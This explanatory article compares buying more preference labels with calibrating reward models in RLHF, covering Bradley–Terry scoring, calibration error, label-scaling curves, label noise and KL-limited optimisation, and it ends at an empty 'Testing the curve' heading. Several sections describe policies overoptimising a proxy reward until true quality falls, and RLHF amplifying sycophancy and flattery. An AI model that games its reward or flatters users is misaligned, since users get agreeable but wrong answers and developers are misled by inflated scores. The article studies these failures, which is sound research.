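# More preference labels or better calibration: what each buys when improving reward models in RLHF

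## Reward models, preference labels and two kinds of calibration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can define with a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a refusal. People can usually pick the better of two responses more easily than they can write a good one, so RLHF uses comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. This record is called a preference label.

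RLHF usually has three stages. First, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on example answers. Next, the developer samples pairs of responses from that model, pays people to label which one they prefer, and trains a reward model to predict the labels. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Labellers never see most of the responses in this last stage, so the reward model's mistakes affect the policy's training without being corrected.

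Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of collecting preference labels well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. The labels also become less useful as the model changes, because they work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

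### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as likely as possible, which means minimising the average over all labelled pairs of

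loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that A wins is 0.82. The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards and eventually past each other.

A reward model's predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single reward score as a probability. The sigmoid of 2.0 is 0.88, but a score of 2.0 for response A does not mean it has an 88% chance of being good.

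The Bradley-Terry formula came from settings with many matches per player, and reward modelling is very different. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. In preference data, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, which isn't enough to estimate its score. The reward model therefore has to use features of the text that many responses share. This lets it score responses it wasn't trained on, but it can also learn to rely on the wrong feature.

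Sun and colleagues also explain that the formula assumes each response has a fixed underlying value, each labeller perceives that value with some personal error, and the difference between the errors on two responses follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. These assumptions exclude errors that all labellers share in the same direction.

### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N: sample N responses to a prompt, score them all, keep the highest. The policy itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, normally under a restraint. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

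maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point. A larger β weakens the restraint. The KL budget is the limit on how far the developer lets the policy move. Best-of-N also moves the distribution, but by at most a modest amount. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. They treat KL as a resource that optimisation uses up. Reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-N does, so they advise against using KL to compare how much the two methods have optimised.

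A budget is necessary because the score becomes a worse measure of what it stands for as optimisation gets stronger. Gao and colleagues measured this by replacing the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The large model's score, called the gold reward, counts as the truth in the experiment, while the optimiser maximises a smaller model's score, called the proxy reward. As they optimised harder against the proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Outside such an experiment, the gold reward is something like what careful people would say on reflection, which no developer can query at will.

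### Accuracy and calibration error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls it "win rate", a term that elsewhere usually means how often one policy's responses beat another's. Accuracy takes no account of how wide the gap is. Expected calibration error (ECE) does. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the predicted probabilities into M bins and takes

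ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |observed frequency in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Say 600 predictions average 0.60 and come true 58% of the time, while another 400 average 0.90 and come true 75% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.072.

Accuracy and calibration often improve together. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 69.56% accuracy and an ECE of 26.72% for a baseline, and 90.90% and 5.18% for a model trained with the paper's method. This ECE is computed on grades of bad, normal and good, so it is not directly comparable with one computed on pairs. But neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees the other. *RewardUQ* computes ECE with every pair entered in both orders. On such a set, a model that gave every response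 the same score would predict 0.5 for every pair and have a perfect ECE, even though it could not rank the responses.

Accuracy is also a limited measure of a reward model. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy" because the developer wants a good policy, but trains a reward model to classify preferences and then scores that model on another set of preferences.

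### Where the errors come from

Some error comes from having too few labels. Many scoring functions fit a small dataset about equally well, and training selects one of them. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a network that reads fixed numerical representations of text, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the best fit. More labels reduce this error directly, though how quickly the gains tail off has to be measured. If the training data held no comparisons of legal advice, for example, adjusting the finished scores will not supply the missing knowledge, although rescaling them may make the predictions less confident.

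Label noise is a different problem. Labellers misread, tire and disagree; *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a realistic disagreement rate of around 25%. Suppose careful judges would choose A over B 90% of the time, and a fifth of all recorded labels flip at random. The recorded rate for A drops to 74%. With enough labels the ranking still comes out right, but the probability stays too close to one half. Rescaling against trusted labels can correct the probability. Preventing the mistakes may be cheaper. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75 after its expert annotators received better instructions.

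Some disagreement, though, reflects real differences in preference rather than noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. If users really split 60 to 40, 0.6 is the correct prediction and there is no noise to remove.

Collecting more labels does not average out systematic bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that effects fade as the dataset grows if they are independent across labellers and over time and centred on the true preference, while a persistent shift in one direction can survive any amount of aggregation. The paper proposes the strain of annotation work as a possible cause of such a shift. This hypothesis has no data behind it so far, but the statistical point does not depend on it.

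Preference labels can themselves be biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set and found that when only one response used list-style formatting, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of that preference may be justified, since a list is sometimes the better answer. Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's mistaken belief, is harder to justify. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised reward model with unlimited data and capacity, and show that if labellers on average prefer responses that agree with the user over ones that correct them (measured in log-odds), the learned reward has the same bias. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of that bias more precise. When they scored controlled responses with public reward models, agreement earned the higher average reward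 on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's error. That test does not separate the bias that came from the labels from any the models added.

Reward models add some bias of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then compared human choices with model scores on the resulting pairs. The exaggerated features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with the human labels and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard Bradley–Terry model, even though its training data had no explicit preference for length. Extra labels can help with this kind of bias if the new pairs break the link between the feature and the score, for instance by pairing good short answers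 with bad long ones, but more pairs like the existing ones probably won't help.

A correction can target a systematic bias directly if someone can name the feature and measure it, but this does not always work. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the state of the art. Removing a single direction from each model's internal activations could reduce biases linked to length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles were resistant to this method. The paper also found that several newer models penalised long correct answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the old preference for length.

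### Two meanings of "calibration"

Researchers use "calibration" for two different post-hoc corrections, which are applied to a trained reward model without retraining it.

Probability calibration makes predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model might predict 90% on a large group of pairs where people agree with it only 75% of the time. Those probabilities correspond to score gaps of 2.2 and 1.1, so halving every score corrects the error without changing how the model ranks any pair. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy reward models in this way after their experiments, and remark that it "does not affect BoN [best-of-N] at all".

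Bias correction subtracts the part of a score that comes from an irrelevant feature. Suppose a correct answer of 100 words scores 1.0, a padded one of 300 words scores 1.3, and scores rise by 0.2 per hundred words regardless of quality. Subtracting 0.4 for the extra 200 words leaves the padded answer at 0.9, below the short one. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibration" in this sense. Its method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that estimate, and it does not use ECE.

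Bharadwaj and colleagues use the term in a third way. Their "miscalibration rate" is an error rate: the share of specially constructed pairs on which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. It averaged 39.4% in their tests. A reader who sees "calibration" in a paper's title therefore has to check which quantity the paper measured.

The two repairs address the same underlying problem, and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) makes this explicit for language models prompted to act as judges. The paper treats each bias as miscalibration within a group of pairs. Suppose a judge predicts 70% on each of a thousand pairs and is right on 70% of them, so that it is perfectly calibrated overall. On the 500 pairs where the favoured response is much longer, people agree with the judge 45% of the time, and on the other 500 they agree 95% of the time. Calibrating each group separately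 lowers the judge's probability for the first group to 45%, which reverses its decisions there. Probability calibration therefore corrects bias once it accounts for the feature responsible, which a single rescaling of all scores does not do.

### A spending decision

A developer who already has a reward model must decide how to spend any remaining money. Half a million dollars buys another small contract's worth of labels, while Huang and colleagues corrected about 300,000 scored responses for length in 30 seconds on one CPU. The cost of running a correction therefore hardly matters, and it is more useful to measure the correction by its label equivalent, the number of extra preference labels that would have produced the same gain. That number is zero for a rescaling that changes no ranking, if the system only ever uses best-of-N. If the correction removes a bias that every labeller shares,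 the number could be larger than any order the developer might place with the same labellers. Someone also has to judge that the feature being corrected for really is irrelevant. Testing that judgement takes a small set of trusted human labels, called anchor labels, which come out of the same budget.

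## How reward-model accuracy grows with the number of labels

To work out a label equivalent, a developer needs to know how much a reward model improves with each extra batch of preference labels. In most published curves, accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of labels doubles, so each further point requires far more labels than the one before. This gain per doubling varies a good deal between datasets, and on some tests it is zero.

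### The early estimates

The first widely quoted figure comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the labels raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 labels add a little over three points.

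Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked the same question about open-ended dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and chose between two replies at each turn, and the researchers trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the choices. For the helpfulness data they fitted

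accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper gives no base for the logarithm here, and the base matters: a doubling of D would be worth 0.45 points in base 10 and 1.04 points with natural logarithms. Elsewhere in the appendix the paper equates (log 10)/400 with 1/174, which only works for natural logarithms. One doubling of the labels therefore buys 0.015 × ln 2, or about one point, very close to the estimate for summaries.

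For their largest model the formula gives the following.

| Comparisons | Accuracy | Gain from the next 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68.4% | 0.14 points |
| 20,000 | 69.5% | 0.07 points |
| 40,000 | 70.5% | 0.04 points |
| 80,000 | 71.5% | 0.02 points |
| 160,000 | 72.6% | 0.01 points |
| 800,000 | 75.0% | 0.002 points |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. The formula predicts that 80% accuracy would take roughly 22 million comparisons. That is too far beyond the data to be a reliable estimate, but it shows how quickly additional labels stop being worth their cost if accuracy grows only logarithmically.

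The two papers disagree about model size. In the dialogue formula, doubling the parameters adds only half a point, half as much as doubling the labels, whereas for summaries, enlarging the model helped more than adding labels. The dialogue pattern also did not carry over cleanly when Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the summary data. The learning curves changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They suggest this may be related to the summaries having been written by a 6-billion-parameter model. Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also made the trends less regular.

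The curve tracks accuracy during single training runs at a fixed learning rate, so the figure for 40,000 labels describes a model halfway through training. A model trained to completion on 40,000 labels might do somewhat better, which would make the true gain from the second 40,000 smaller than the curve shows.

Average accuracy over all held-out pairs can also overstate how well the reward model compares good replies. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both replies had high scores. They suggest that this happens because good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. As the policy improves, it produces more such pairs.

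### Slopes differ between datasets

The accuracy gained from doubling the number of labels varies with the dataset and the model, and can exceed one point. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of four public preference datasets, which ranged from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses, where accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the model. On every dataset, larger models gained less per doubling.

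They also plotted the share of its final accuracy that a model reaches with each share of the data. On HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, 10–25% of the data was enough for more than 95% of the final accuracy. SafeRLHF needed at least half. The older formula of one point per doubling implies something similar to the HH-RLHF result. If accuracy ends at 72%, then 95% of it is 68.4%, which a model reaches with less than 10% of the labels. Accuracy that never stops rising can look saturated on this measure because random guessing already gives 50%, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of HH-RLHF is redundant.

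*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a 2026 paper on using small models as annotators, trained a 125-million-parameter model on increasing shares of human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data. Average accuracy was 60.4% with 10% of the data, 63.1% with 20%, 64.8% with 30%, 65.6% with 40% and 64.9% with 50%. Each doubling up to 40% added about the same amount, 2.7 points and then 2.5. The paper describes the results as diminishing returns beyond 30–40% of the data, but the only departure from the pattern is the 0.7-point drop between 40% and 50%, which could easily be chance.

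Shen and colleagues cite the Llama 2 developers' report that reward-model accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million examples. So accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs seems to keep rising slowly with more labels, up to the largest datasets anyone has tried.

Accuracy on other kinds of pair improves less dependably with more labels. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, where adding data often made no difference and sometimes did harm. The choice of training dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated labels, did best on the chat category at every sample size, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF even gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, apparently on the safety category, because SafeRLHF's examples were closer to that part of the test. This doesn't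 show that its labels are better in general, since the same dataset lost to HH-RLHF on reasoning.

### Fifteen million votes

Human labels are too expensive to extend these curves by another factor of a hundred. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used public votes instead. They took pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs, on which they trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

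Before StackExchange was chosen as the data source, the same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, the StackExchange model scored 84.4%, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. At a gain of one point per doubling of the labels, no realistic number of extra labels would close the 15-point gap between Quora and StackExchange. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone did almost as well as pairs from the full site, at 83.3%, so similarity to the benchmark's subject matter can't fully explain why one source beats another.

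They then tracked test loss, the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs, as training went on. The results split three ways.

On adversarial tests, where the worse response is well written but contains a planted error or misses the point, loss kept falling as the number of labels grew, following a power law for all three model sizes.

On objective tests, where one answer is verifiably correct, the benefit of more labels depended on the model's size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on basic programming and instruction following, but its loss increased on harder tests such as graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. A developer with a small reward model could therefore buy many labels without seeing any benefit on this kind of task.

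On subjective tests, more data did not help at any size. Loss levelled off quickly or rose. The judgements in these tests came from votes in a public chatbot arena, trained annotators following guidelines, and GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues suspect that their models and some of the test judges valued style differently. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while those judges still rewarded both. When they adjusted for four style features (length, lists, headers and bold text), the 72-billion-parameter model overtook the 7-billion one on the arena votes and the trained annotators' labels. But accuracy still did not improve with more data, and they leave open why. The adjustment also made little difference to the results on the trained annotators' labels, so style is a poor explanation for the flat curve there.

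The style analysis shows that extra labels can slowly reduce a length bias, which matters when choosing between labels and corrections. On held-out StackExchange pairs where people preferred the longer answer, the model was right 82% of the time from very early in training. Where they preferred the shorter one, its accuracy began at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model first learned that longer answers tend to win, then spent most of its training learning the exceptions. More pairs of the same kind can therefore reduce a length bias if the model relies on length more than the labellers do and enough of the pairs favour the shorter answer. But this took millions of pairs, and the votes themselves somewhat favoured longer answers, which limited how neutral the model could become by fitting them.

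StackExchange votes can also replace some purchased labels. The researchers fine-tuned models on three public preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, with and without training on StackExchange first. The 72-billion-parameter model's style-adjusted accuracy on arena votes was 64.8%, 65.1% and 68.1% without the StackExchange training, and 66.7%, 66.9% and 68.9% with it. Training on StackExchange and then 7,000 pairs gave higher accuracy than training on 100,000 pairs alone. The benefit shrank from 1.9 points with the smallest dataset to 0.8 with the largest. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so these results don't isolate the effect of size, but a smaller benefit with more labels makes sense because a model that has already learned something about preferences gains less from each new label.

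*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports clean power laws for reward models, given enough data, but in parameters and compute rather than the number of labels. Someone deciding whether to buy more labels can't use these laws to estimate how much the next batch would help.

### Curated and uncurated pairs

If the source of the pairs matters this much, cleaning a dataset may help more than enlarging it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. People checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol that required them, for example, to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code executed before judging it. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. In a second stage, reward models trained on this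 data filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

One experiment compared reward models trained on raw and curated data, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. In the second stage, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, which was trained on a small, clean seed set. With curated pairs, the average benchmark score kept rising as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

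Liu and colleagues put all the originally human-labelled pairs into the first stage, so the 12 million pairs that added nothing came from other sources, largely language models. We can therefore infer little from this result about what 12 million new human judgements would do. Selecting the 290,000 pairs also took people, language models and repeated training runs, so their number understates the effort involved.

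The researchers also trained on the pairs the pipeline had rejected, after reversing the labels so that the losing response became the winner. This improved scores at every stage, and in the final models it raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would have gained nothing, so many of the rejected labels must have been wrong in a way the pipeline could detect.

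Two smaller experiments separate the ingredients. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which is effectively nothing, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 over the seed model. The second experiment varied how the human annotators worked:

| Human curation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
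| They also see a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| They follow the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

Each method used a different subset of pairs, and the subsets had already produced models up to 0.6 points apart. The 0.4-point gain from plain judgements of two responses, which are what a standard labelling contract tends to deliver, may therefore not be real, but the 3.2-point gain almost certainly is. If each doubling of the labels added as many benchmark points as the dialogue formula predicts, which is only a guess, matching the 3.2-point gain would take about three doublings, or eight times as many labels.

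Information about how strongly people hold a preference can also reduce the number of labelled pairs a reward model needs. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a dataset with four human judgements per pair. Their method has the model score two responses further apart when the four annotators agree. It matched the standard method's final score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, with about 30% fewer pairs, but it requires several judgements of every pair. Annotators' own statements of preference strength gave no significant gain, and their response times didn't help.

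### What noisy test labels do to the curve

All these accuracies depend on the labels in the test set, and those contain mistakes too. Let a be the true accuracy, meaning the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the response that careful judges would pick. Let e be the share of test labels flipped at random. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is sound, and also when both are wrong:

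measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

With e = 0.25, a reward model that is right 80% of the time has a measured accuracy of 65%, and one that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 70%. The better model makes half as many mistakes, but its measured accuracy is only five points higher. A perfect model would score 75%.

If two labellers each err independently at rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the pairs, because they agree when both are wrong. A disagreement rate of 25% therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, not 25%. Labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work agreed 73–77% of the time, which implies an e of 13–16%. At those error rates, the measured gain of 1.1 points per doubling corresponds to a true gain of 1.5 or 1.6. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their own researchers and the crowdworkers,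 in a sample of some 320 pairs. If both groups erred equally often, e would be close to 0.25, and the measured gain of one point per doubling would correspond to a true gain of about two.

These corrections are probably too generous. Some disagreement reflects taste rather than error. A model can also learn the habits of the people who labelled both its training and test sets, and then score well by matching their mistakes.

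The formula is linear in a, so if e stays the same along the curve, random noise multiplies the slope by 1 − 2e and lowers the ceiling to 1 − e. It cannot make a rising curve flat or make it level off at fewer labels. It can, however, hide the later gains. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A true gain of two points that shows up as one is easy to miss at that size, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the labels have stopped helping. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on a different labelling task, cites earlier research showing that label errors make benchmarks unstable once models approach the accuracy of the labels.

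Noise of this kind could plausibly explain why curves seem to level off in the low seventies on crowdworkers' labels, including HH-RLHF. Several other plateaus need a different explanation. Liu and colleagues tested their curated and uncurated models on the same benchmarks, so errors in those benchmarks can't explain why only one curve rose. Nor can test errors explain the 15-point gap between StackExchange and Quora, which appeared on a single test set. WorldPM's smallest model stayed flat on tests with verifiable answers, where e should be close to zero, so limited capacity is the more likely cause. Shen and colleagues saw RewardBench scores fall with more data, and random errors in the test could not have turned a real improvement into a decline.

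WorldPM's subjective results are harder to judge because the curves show loss instead of accuracy, and noise affects loss differently. If a quarter of the test labels are flipped, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly has its lowest loss, 0.56, when it gives the correct response a 75% probability of being preferred, which is a score gap of 1.1. If further training widens the gap to 2.0, the loss rises to 0.63, although the model's choices stay the same. Rescaling the scores would undo this increase. However, Wang and colleagues fitted a multiplier for the score gap in their style analysis, and the loss still didn't improve with more data, so overconfidence on noisy labels doesn't seem to be the full explanation.

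Errors that a reward model shares with the test labels can make its measured accuracy fall as the model improves, which random label errors cannot do. Suppose labellers wrongly chose the longer response on a tenth of the test pairs. A reward model with the same bias is marked correct on all of those pairs, and one that has lost the bias loses up to ten points of measured accuracy.

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random and found that models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy, which they describe as fairly robust. But if the peak was around 70%, a model that kept 79% of it would be only 55% accurate, barely better than guessing. The flipped labels improved calibration on UltraFeedback, at least as measured by expected calibration error, which fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the noise pushed predicted probabilities towards one half.

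Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the pairs in five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Some of the disagreements must be the model's own mistakes, so they show which pairs to check and roughly how many labels are open to question, but they don't measure the error rate.

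Cleaning a test set takes far fewer labels than cleaning the much larger training set. If single labels are wrong 15% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong about 6% of the time. The measured curve then keeps 88% of its true slope instead of 70%. For a test set of 2,000 pairs, this takes 4,000 extra labels. By the dialogue formula, a developer who already has 80,000 training labels would need more than that to gain a tenth of a point of accuracy. Experiments can also avoid human test labels by scoring responses with a gold reward model, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does with 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

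## How the trained policy improves with the number of labels

Developers buy preference labels to get a better policy, but the gain from more labels is harder to trace in the policy than in the reward model, because the policy's quality also depends on how hard the developer optimises. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments with a simulated gold reward.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

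Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of gold reward in their experiments. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. Then

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. (This β is unrelated to the one in the training objective.) If best-of-N has α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, or N of about 150. At 9 nats, or N of about 22,000, it has dropped to 0.75, so the developer would have sampled 150 times as many responses and lost a quarter of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the prediction held.

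*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, with no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements instead of the gold reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Part of the shortfall comes from random error. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking responses with a high proxy reward then still raises the gold reward, but only by a fraction Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the apparent improvement. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of noise makes the gain smaller, but it can't make the gold reward fall. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from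 the responses in the training data. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect errors like this to account for most of β, and a bias correction targets the same errors.

More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but α and β didn't follow clean trends as the dataset grew, although they had when the reward model grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for longer on the same labels barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

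Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the value of buying labels in stages. Suppose a developer splits the optimisation into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the final gold reward is higher by β × d × log k. They did not test this prediction.

### A limit on what M labels can achieve

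*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) derives a law for the number of labels from a simple model of selection. In the model, each response in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how far labels collected on some prompts carry over to others. The developer has labels for M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. This excludes adaptive collection, where the developer uses earlier labels to choose which pairs to label next and the curve may look different.

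The starting policy picks a candidate without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the labels. Its average improvement over μ satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and the logarithm is natural. The proof establishes one ceiling for the budget and another for the labels, and the lower of the two applies.

The budget ceiling rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy the reward is normal with mean μ, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Putting this into the inequality and dividing by t gives

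gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues' formulas have much the same square-root rise before the gold reward starts to fall.

For the label ceiling, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. The trained policy therefore can't beat an imaginary chooser who knows the exact gold reward of every compared response, takes the best one that is a candidate for the prompt, and falls back on a default worth μ if they are all worse than that. Call this chooser's improvement over μ Z. The value of e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − μ)) over the compared candidates. There are at most 2pM of those on average, so

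average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).

Because the exponential function is convex, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and choosing the best t as before gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The policy improves slowly with more labels because very good responses are rare. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so each further increase of the same size requires multiplying the number of draws. If one response in a thousand is a candidate for a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and 600,000 can support at most 3.8.

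Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this limit. Take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses about M labels and gives a complete ranking if the labels are exact. For each prompt, draw about e^K of the ranked candidates at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and pick the highest ranked. Picking one of s responses in this way costs at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. When K and p√M are large, the gain is close to

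σ √(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Because log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when p is fixed and M is large. If the labels are noisy, the developer can rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. The errors average out as the number of comparisons per response grows, so the law has the same form, but the guarantee is weaker for small datasets.

The result also implies that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy can't use all the information in the labels, and a larger one allows more optimisation than the labels can support. When the number of labels doubles, the budget should therefore grow by 0.69 nats. For best-of-N, which uses about log N − 1 nats when N is large, this means doubling N. The rule doesn't translate directly into a KL setting for reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL for the same improvement.

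This theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the part of the proof that shows the gain is achievable, the proxy reward of each response equals its expected gold reward given the labels, so optimising harder against the proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. Optimising harder against a real reward model can lower it, because the model's scores can be less accurate for the responses that optimisation favours.

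### Testing the curve

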